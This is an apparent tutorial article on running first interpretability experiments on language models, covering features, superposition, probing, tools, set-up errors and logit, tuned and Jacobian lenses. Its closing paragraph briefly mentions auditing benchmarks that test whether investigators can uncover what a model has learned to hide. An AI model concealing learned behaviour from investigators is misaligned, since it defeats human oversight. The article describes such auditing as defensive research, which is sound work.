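# First interpretability experiments on language models: how to run them and what they show about learned features

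## What a language model computes and what counts as a feature

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model takes a text as input and outputs a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. In between, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who can run an open model in Python can easily print these numbers, overwrite some of them, run the rest of the computation and compare the outputs. The research problem is to work out what the numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computation.

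Most small experiments concern features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being singular. Following one sentence through a model helps show how a list of numbers could represent such a property.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) illustrate their subject by asking why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". The noun next to the verb is plural, so to get the verb right, the model has to carry the grammatical number of "report" forward across three words.

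The model receives the part before the verb. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "report" is usually one token, while a rarer one like "Impressionists" may be several. Each token corresponds to a row in a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the width in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. At this stage, the vector at the last token does not depend on any earlier word.

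This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A typical layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP.

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a short vector of often 64 or 128 numbers. For the current position *i* it compares its own query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights that are positive and add up to one:

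$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the keys. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix to bring it back to width *d*, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. In the example, a head at the last token that puts most of its weight on "report" can copy across the fact that "report" is singular. Without attention heads the verb could never agree with a distant subject, since no other part of the model connects one position to another.

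The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has an output vector of width *d*, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream. One can therefore treat a neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector. The better the stream matches the neuron's input weights, the more of that vector the MLP adds.

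After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which has one column of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final stream with that token's column, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to each logit and divides by the total. The total cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so if the logit of "has" is 2 higher than that of "have", "has" is *e*² or about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the logits of the other tens of thousands of tokens are. Researchers usually measure this logit difference in experiments on a choice between two words.

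### The residual stream as a sum

Since every component works by addition, the final stream at the last position is nothing more than the embedding plus everything that the layers have added to it:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{layers}} m_l$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of one attention head and $m_l$ is the output of one layer's MLP. Ferrando and colleagues extend the sum to the logits. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear, so we can multiply each term separately and write the logits as a sum with one term per component.

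In a made-up example, the embedding contributes −0.3 to the margin of "has" over "have", a head that attends to "report" contributes +1.9, a head that attends to "Impressionists" −0.8, the MLPs together +0.9, and all remaining heads +0.3, for a total of 2.0. This breakdown takes a few lines of code to produce and shows which components are worth examining.

Most of the basic experiments are operations on this sum. One stops the sum after a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix to translate the activations into words. Activation patching replaces one term with the matching term from a run on another prompt. Ablation removes a term, and steering adds one.

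Layer normalisation complicates the sum. It rescales the stream to a standard size before each block and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Experimenters usually fix this factor at its value in the run under study, which keeps the sum exact for that run.

The other, more serious catch is that the terms depend on one another, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University site, points out. If we add a vector at layer 5, every MLP and attention head from layer 6 on computes its output from a changed input, through nonlinear functions. So deleting the +1.9 head in the example would not reliably leave a margin of 0.1. The note argues that the additive structure alone gives interpretability methods no support, and that each method has to be justified by its empirical results. That seems right for interventions. The sum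 exactly describes a run that has already happened, but to learn what a change would do, we have to make the change and run the model again.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers agree more on examples of features than on a definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model that predicts protein structures may rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet. The paper settles on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

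Later writers still define features differently. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, return to human-interpretable properties of the input that the activations encode. Their examples for the token "dog" include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The choice of definition affects what evidence is needed. Suppose a classifier can tell from the activations whether a text is French. That is good evidence of a feature under Rai and colleagues' definition, but Barez and colleagues would also want to see the output change when someone manipulates the structure.

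*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises a further objection. A program may contain a variable that counts how often a loop has run. The counter has a clear purpose but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a network could well contain similar quantities. Anyone who looks only for properties of the text will miss or mislabel them. For an afternoon's experiment, the loose definition (a property of the input that the model represents internally) is good enough, provided the experimenter reports separately whether the model uses that property.

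According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction, and when several features are present together, their vectors add up.

Take an activation of only two numbers. Let the direction for "French text" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "plural subject" be (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they stand at right angles. If French is present with strength 3 and plural subject with strength 1, the activation is

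3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6).

The dot product of the activation (1.8, 2.6) with the French direction (0.8, 0.6) is 1.8 × 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.6 = 3, which is the strength of French. The dot product with the plural-subject direction is 1. Subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) from the activation removes French and leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which represents only the plural subject. A linear probe uses a dot product like this to read a feature's strength, and steering changes that strength by adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction. In a real model, the directions aren't given and have to be found.

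It is not known how much of a model works this way. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some features, and Barez and colleagues count the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned vectors) as evidence for it. The strong form covers all features, and the same evidence gives it little support because linear methods find linear structure and miss the rest. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also separate the claim that a feature occupies a single dimension from the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The 2022 definition had treated these as one claim. The second can be true without the first, which allows for features that need a plane or a curve, such as those in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

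Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Suppose the two-number example has a third feature, "computer code", with direction (0, 1). A text with code at strength 2 and no French then gives the activation (0, 2), and the French reading is 1.2 instead of 0. A model can still work despite such interference if the overlaps are small and the features seldom occur together. The overlaps can be much smaller with more dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks in 2022, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

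A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. There is some reason to hope for one neuron per feature instead, because the nonlinear function in the MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons preferred axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes, since rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. If neurons represent features in superposition, some of them will be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the two-number example, both numbers respond to both French and plural subject even before the third feature is added, because the directions are tilted. Researchers disagree about how many real neurons are polysemantic and to what degree.

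### Present, used, or never asked about

The experiments come from research communities that began with different questions. Barez and colleagues trace one line of work back to Elman, who in 1991 plotted the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. Probing became routine in language research between about 2016 and 2019. Researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to test whether parts of speech or sentence length could be recovered from a given layer.

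Zeiler and Fergus reported in 2014 that early layers of an image classifier detect edges and deeper layers detect more complex patterns. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, also working on vision models, proposed describing whole networks as circuits, which are features connected by understandable algorithms. Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to transformers in 2021, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

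Probing can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there until a later component cancels it, so much information survives to the last layer whether or not anything depends on it. For example, a probe at the last token of "A report about the Impressionists" would very probably detect a plural noun, because that token's embedding is one of the terms in the sum, yet the model still predicts a singular verb. Testing whether the plural noun affects the verb prediction at all requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the logit difference. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

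Probing and patching both require the experimenter to name a property beforehand. Rai and colleagues call this targeted study and distinguish it from open-ended study, in which the experimenter looks for whatever the model has learned, including things nobody thought to ask about. Inspecting neurons or the units of a sparse autoencoder, called latents, is open-ended study.

| Experiment | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
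|---|---|---|
| Reading activations as words | An intermediate activation already favours certain next tokens | Whether later layers depend on it |
| Linear probe | A chosen property is present in a form that a linear readout can recover | Whether the model uses it |
| Plotting geometry | The values of a property, such as days of the week, lie in a regular arrangement | Whether the model computes with that arrangement |
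| Activation patching | An activation affects a chosen output | Exactly which information in it has the effect |
| Steering | Adding a direction shifts behaviour | Whether the model relies on that direction in ordinary use |
| Removing a direction | Behaviour depends on something along that direction | Whether the direction carries only the intended feature |
| Inspecting neurons and latents | A candidate feature that nobody specified in advance | Whether the human label fits, and whether the model uses it |

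An open-ended search produces candidate explanations of what a latent tracks. A latent that fires on twenty French sentences may track French, accented letters, or European place names. To decide between these, the experimenter has to return to targeted tests, which specify the property in advance.

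## Choosing a question, a model and a tool

The experimenter first has to choose a behaviour to explain. The model should do it reliably and give a short answer, ideally one token. The experimenter can then score every run by the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, instead of reading and grading text. The experimenter also needs a matched prompt that differs in one detail and for which the other answer is right. When two prompts differ in only one word, any difference between their activations must come from that word.

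A good first question is how a model does the name task, which is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each name is one token, and changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Another good question is where the model stores the grammatical number of the subject until it reaches the verb. "The report about the Impressionists" needs "has" and "The reports about the Impressionists" needs "have", and the two prompts differ by one letter.

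"How does the model decide whether an argument is convincing?" is a bad first question. A small model probably can't do this, in which case there is no mechanism to find. The answer would also be a paragraph long, which makes it hard to score. And two essays that differ in how convincing they are also differ in length, vocabulary and topic, any of which could explain a difference in the activations. A narrower question sometimes avoids these problems. The prompts "I loved the film. It was" and "I hated the film. It was" still concern opinion, and you can score the model's response by comparing the logits of "great" and "terrible".

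The next step is to check the model's behaviour by running it on a few dozen such prompts and computing the logit difference, before looking at anything internal. On the name task, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, measured an average logit difference of 3.484 in favour of the right name for GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. A difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, which leaves plenty of room for an intervention to show an effect.

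An average can hide a failure, though. Suppose a model scores "Mary" 5 above "John" when Mary is right, and 1 above "John" when John is right. The margins for the right answer are 5 and −1. Their average of 2 suggests that the model can do the task, but it picks Mary every time. So it's best to use each name equally often as the answer and to report both the average and the share of prompts the model gets right.

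### Which model to open

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. It runs on a laptop without a GPU, and there is a long literature to compare results with. But it is old and weak and doesn't follow instructions, so a finding about it may not hold for a current model.

Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, is the better choice for questions about learning, because EleutherAI released snapshots from throughout training. Running the has/have test on a series of snapshots could show when the model starts to get it right.

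For realistic behaviour, such as answering questions or refusing requests, the usual choices are small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The newest small ones in late 2026 are Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but the previous generation is a more sensible default for a first project. According to TransformerLens' *qwen3_5 module* page, Qwen3.5 has three layers of linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the earlier text, so those layers have no table of weights $a_{ij}$, which most attention-head experiments start from. Dense Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters avoid this problem. Gemma 3 starts at 270 million parameters, and Google's *Gemma Scope* offers sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The smallest Qwen3.5 would work equally well for probing or steering the residual stream.

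The chat versions of these models are trained with markers around the user's message and may behave oddly without them. Qwen3 also has a reasoning mode, which should be off if the experiment scores the first token of the answer.

In any model family, a dense model is easier to study than a mixture-of-experts model. In a dense model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Two matched prompts may therefore go through different experts, which makes it hard to compare neuron activations between them, and an intervention at layer 5 may change which experts run at layer 6. All the experts also take up memory, although each token uses only a few.

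Rounding errors also matter more. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny error can change which one the router selects and make the logits jump. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that at 2 bytes per number, the resulting error in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, has a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a margin of 3.484, but it could hide the effect of a minor component. Loading the original weights without preprocessing and using more bytes per number both help.

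### Hooks, caches and tools

A hook is a function that the experimenter attaches to a point in the model. Whenever the computation reaches that point, the software passes the current activation to the function. The function can save a copy of the activation or return a changed version, which the model then uses instead. An activation cache is a dictionary of the copies saved during one run, keyed by hook point name.

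In TransformerLens, a Python library for this kind of work, the behaviour check and a cache take a few lines:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

mary = model.to_tokens(" Mary", prepend_bos=False)[0]
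john = model.to_tokens(" John", prepend_bos=False)[0]
assert len(mary) == len(john) == 1      # each answer must be one token

print((logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item())
print(cache["blocks.6.hook_in"].shape)  # (1, 15, 768)
```

The last line shows the residual stream as it enters block 6 (the seventh, since counting starts at 0). The single prompt has fifteen positions, fourteen for the text and one for a start token, and each position has 768 numbers.

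You can edit an activation by passing a hook function to `run_with_hooks`. A good first test of a new hook is to have it set the whole activation to zero. If the logits stay the same, the hook isn't working, often because the function computes a new value but doesn't return it.

Many tutorials still load models with an older command, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. This command adjusted a model's weights on loading, for instance by merging the scale factors of layer normalisation into the next matrix, whereas the April 2026 release of TransformerLens keeps the original weights (Larson, *TransformerLens 3.0*, 2026). The adjustment doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but it does change the activations. A newcomer who follows an old tutorial may therefore get numbers that differ from the tutorial's without having made a mistake. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the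 old numbers.

TransformerLens is the natural tool to start with for a standard transformer because it uses the same names for the same parts in every model. It now supports more than 9,000 models. Callum McDougall's ARENA course teaches the basic experiments in TransformerLens, with exercises and solutions. Gemma and Llama models require an access token from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models.

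nnsight, at version 0.8.4 in November 2026, works with any PyTorch model, including one that the experimenter built. Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, one reads or overwrites a layer's output as if it were an ordinary variable. The names are those of the original code, so they differ from model to model. The same block can run on a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded. That makes nnsight the tool to pick for an unusual architecture or for a model that doesn't fit on one's own machine.

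SAELens loads and trains sparse autoencoders. Its autoencoders are standard PyTorch modules, so they accept activations from either of the other libraries as long as the experimenter matches the hook names. Neuronpedia is a website that requires no code. Users can type in a sentence to see which latents respond, search more than 50 million latents and vectors, or steer a model. It hosts GPT-2 small, the smallest Pythia and most of the Gemma and Qwen models above. An experimenter can spend an hour there to find out whether an idea is worth programming.

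MURANO, released in August 2026, chains operations into a pipeline that loads prompts, records activations, picks out components, intervenes on them and scores the results. It uses nnsight, SAELens and other libraries, and converts names and formats between them. By its developers' count, a search through GPT-2 small's attention heads took 17 statements in MURANO and 35 in plain nnsight, but they did not test whether people work faster with it. They also repeated two published studies. On the name task, they identified the same three heads as mattering most for the right answer. In a study of true and false statements, the effects of their interventions came within 0.03 of the originals, but the accuracies of some probes differed by up to 10.5 percentage points, so a ready-made pipeline doesn't guarantee that published results will be reproduced exactly. MURANO makes most sense for someone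 who already knows what each step does and wants to run many variations.

Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey comes with notebooks of worked examples that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers. Notebooks like these suit someone who wants to start from a known result and change one thing at a time.

In August 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the operations each tool supports. In the table, "own code" means users must write the operation themselves or add a companion package.

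| Tool | Record activations | Split logits by component | Patch | Edit or read attention weights | Steer | Use SAEs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | yes | yes | yes | yes | own code | own code | own code |
| nnsight | yes | own code | yes | own code | own code | own code | own code |
| SAELens | yes | own code | own code | own code | own code | yes | none found |
| Neuronpedia | yes | own code | none found | none found | yes | yes | yes |
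| MURANO | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

MURANO's developers chose the columns, so its full row is to be expected. "Own code" is often less work than it sounds. Steering in TransformerLens, for example, takes a two-line hook function that adds a vector.

### How much memory it takes

A model's weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so at 4 bytes each it needs about 0.5 GB. A cache can easily be larger. Suppose we save the residual stream at 13 points (the embedding and the output of each of the 12 layers) for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens:

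13 × 768 × 20 × 1,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.8 GB.

It is easy to forget how much space the logits take. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so keeping the logits at every position of these prompts would take another 4 GB. Keeping only the logits at the last position would take 0.2 GB.

With 8 billion parameters, the weights alone need 32 GB at 4 bytes each, or 16 GB at the more usual 2 bytes. The GPUs in free online notebooks typically have about 16 GB in total, so the model would leave no room for anything else. The same cache for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, comes to

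33 × 4,096 × 20 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 5.4 GB.

Saving only the last token of each prompt cuts this to 0.27 GB, which is enough for many experiments. The weights are harder to shrink. Storing them at 4 bits each brings them down to about 4 GB, but the rounding changes the activations somewhat. One can also rent a bigger GPU or run the experiment on NDIF. For large models, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a faster library with a tool that works out which GPU a given model needs. A first project can avoid the problem by using Qwen3-1.7B, which needs only about 3.4 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

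### Set-up errors

The most common mistakes at this stage produce wrong numbers without an error message, and many come from the tokenizer. According to TransformerLens' *bridge module* page, "hello", "Hello" and "hello" with a space in front are three different tokens. After "gave a drink to", the likely next token is "Mary" with a space in front, so the logit of "Mary" without the space is the wrong one to measure. Because the space is part of the next token, the prompt shouldn't end in one.

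Tokenizers split longer or rarer words into several tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so if "Eiffel" were the answer, the first token's logit would also count towards other words that begin with "E" as a token. Splitting also misaligns paired prompts. Position 4 (counting from 0) holds "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in" but "in" in "The Great Wall is in", so copying the activation at that position from one run to the other would match part of a landmark's name with a preposition. Choosing words with the same number of tokens avoids this problem, and printing both prompts token by token shows whether they line up.

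When the prompts in a batch have different lengths, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, position −1 of a short prompt is padding instead of its last word.

The start token, a special token in front of the text, causes off-by-one errors. TransformerLens adds one by default, so "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has 11 positions there but 10 in nnsight's GPT-2 example. A position number copied from one library to the other then points to the wrong token. The same can happen within TransformerLens, because its `generate` function ignores the library's start-token setting and follows the tokenizer's default. A model always trained with a start token can also predict badly without one.

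TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to put their weight on the first position when they have nothing useful to copy. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first position. Plots of attention therefore often show heads that attend almost entirely to position 0, which rarely means that the first word matters.

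The residual stream at the first position is often anomalous as well, with a vector many times longer than the others. If the first vector in a text has length 3,000 and the other 19 have length 100, the first outweighs all the rest in an average over positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its activations are the same for every prompt that begins with the same start token and carry no information about the text that follows. It's usually best to drop this position from averages, plots and the training data of probes. If there is no start token, the first word takes its place, so a prompt that opens with the word under study, such as "Mary", will have distorted activations at that word.

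## Reading activations as words

The quickest experiment is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream after some layer, skips all the remaining layers, and turns the stream into logits as if it were the final one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one token position, norm is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. One then prints the few tokens with the highest scores. With the model and cache from the name task, this takes four lines:

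```python
for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    h = cache[f"blocks.{layer}.hook_out"][:, -1:, :]
    scores = model.unembed(model.ln_final(h))[0, 0]
    print(layer, [model.tokenizer.decode([i]) for i in scores.topk(5).indices.tolist()])
```

The last line printed should match the model's real prediction, because no layers are skipped at that point. If it doesn't, the code probably omits the final normalisation.

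*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, works through the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. To continue it well, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs. Around layer 15, the top tokens are words like "been", "not" and "a", which fit after "has" but are unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

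Such a list is easy to overinterpret, because eight tokens at each of 16 layers make 128 words, and someone who knows the answer will notice the one that fits. A fairer test is to choose the words beforehand, say "spider" and "beetle", and track both through the layers on a few dozen prompts.

### Why early layers read as nonsense

The logit lens assumes that a feature has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end. Training doesn't force this, because the model only unembeds the final stream. Suppose that in a model with two numbers per activation, the unembedding column for "spider" is (1, 0), but layer 5 writes the spider feature along (0, 1), and a later MLP converts one into the other. An activation of (0, 2) after layer 5 would then represent "spider" with strength 2, but the lens would give "spider" a score of 0 and rank a token with a column near (0, 1) highest. A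 layer may therefore contain the answer even when the lens doesn't show it.

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions on two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the paper's example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing was interpretable before layer 21.

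Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring the lens output as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. In the two-number example, training would produce an $A_\ell$ that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0). The tuned lens predicted text substantially better than the logit lens, and the features that most influenced its output also influenced the model's output.

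However, a map trained to predict the final answer can do so from clues, whether or not the model has worked out the answer yet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt where the model has to identify Mars on the way to answering "red". The lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, and "Mars" only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens is therefore good for measuring how early one can predict the output, but poor for finding intermediate steps.

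### Which component wrote the answer

Direct logit attribution is the name for splitting the final logit difference into one term per component, as in the has/have example. An exact split has to include the final normalisation. In Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, this divides the final residual stream *x* by its root mean square *s* and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, collected in a vector *g*. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is then

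$$\frac{1}{s}\,\big(g \odot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})\big)\cdot x \;=\; \sum_{c} \frac{u \cdot c}{s}, \qquad u = g \odot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})$$

where $w$ is a token's unembedding column, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and *c* runs over the components. The split works because we hold *s* at its value in this run. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean, which is linear and so divides up in the same way, and adds a constant, which becomes one more term.

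Here is the sum with made-up numbers, for a model with two numbers per activation, *u* = (2, 1) and *s* = 5:

| Component | Output *c* | *u* · *c* | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 1.5) | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Head A | (5, 1) | 11 | +2.2 |
| Head B | (−1, −2) | −4 | −0.8 |
| MLP | (4, 0.5) | 8.5 | +1.7 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 15 | 3.0 |

Head A adds most to the difference in favour of "Mary", and head B reduces it. If we delete head A's output and keep *s* at 5, the difference drops from 3.0 to 0.8. But the remaining stream is (2, 0), and its root mean square is only about 1.4. If the model recomputes the normalisation, it divides 4 by 1.4 instead of 5, and the difference is 2.8, almost what it was before.

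The shares also count only each component's direct contribution to the logits. A head that only influences where a later head attends can have a share near zero and still be essential. Finding such heads requires activation patching.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, but calculates it from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one slightly changes each number in the activation at layer ℓ. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

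$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, every position *t* in each prompt, and every position *t′* from *t* onward. On a single prompt, the derivatives depend on how the model uses the activation there. Averaging keeps the words that a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text, so the lens can pick up words the model isn't about to say next. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

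*J-Space* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the Gemma prompt about webs. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

The main experiment in Gurnee and colleagues' paper tests whether the model uses such words. Each token has a Jacobian lens vector, which is the direction in the activations that raises that token's score. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" is readable in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the answer that fits the new word in 54% of trials on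 Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to represent the animal before it gets to the number. Swapping the answers themselves ("8" for "6") only worked at later layers, a median of about 17% of the model's depth after the animal swap. If the "spider" vector simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The paper also argues that these readable vectors act like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, a small shared store that many processes can read from. It takes no position on whether models have experiences. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into a combination of a few Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the lens-vector part for another concept's, the new concept's word appeared in the model's top five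 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

The exceptions matter more to someone who wants to use the lens. A word can be readable without playing a part in the task at hand. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had been just as readable during that task. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed practically no numbers until someone asked how long the lines were.

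The Jacobian lens outperformed the other lenses on all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic and rhymes. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and it needs no setup.

The Jacobian lens also works on open models. Anthropic released the code, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. The lens's developers warn that swaps easily overshoot in small models, and they got better results by swapping at fewer layers. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version called J++ Lens in October 2026. Fitting a lens from scratch takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. With that many prompts, a model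 of width 2,048 would need 20,480 passes, run in batches. *JLence*, one person's reimplementation, runs on a Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

GPT-2 may be a poor choice for the Jacobian lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so this result alone isn't surprising. But it also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is more troubling because its average over later positions should help there. The post didn't test whether the lens can find unspoken intermediate steps, its main use, so we don't know whether it works for that on GPT-2.

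The same post describes how scoring lenses by rank can be misleading. One altered version of the Jacobian lens seemed to perform best at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic filler. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can score well by producing them regardless of the prompt, a problem that is obvious when the tokens are printed.

### Asking a language model to describe an activation

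A lens can only list single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Other methods have a language model write a description of the activation.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training. You write a prompt with a pattern and a placeholder, such as "Paris: a city in France. Oak: a kind of tree. X:", and replace the activation at "X" with one saved from another run. If that activation represents a spider, the model may continue with "an animal with eight legs". The method needs one hook to save the activation and another to insert it.

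LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues in the same year, fine-tunes a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. A training example might pair activations from a model told to talk like a pirate with the question "How will the model speak?" and the correct answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a more diverse set of tasks. They report that their oracles handled kinds of questions outside the training data and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks, which test whether an investigator can uncover what a model has learned to hide.

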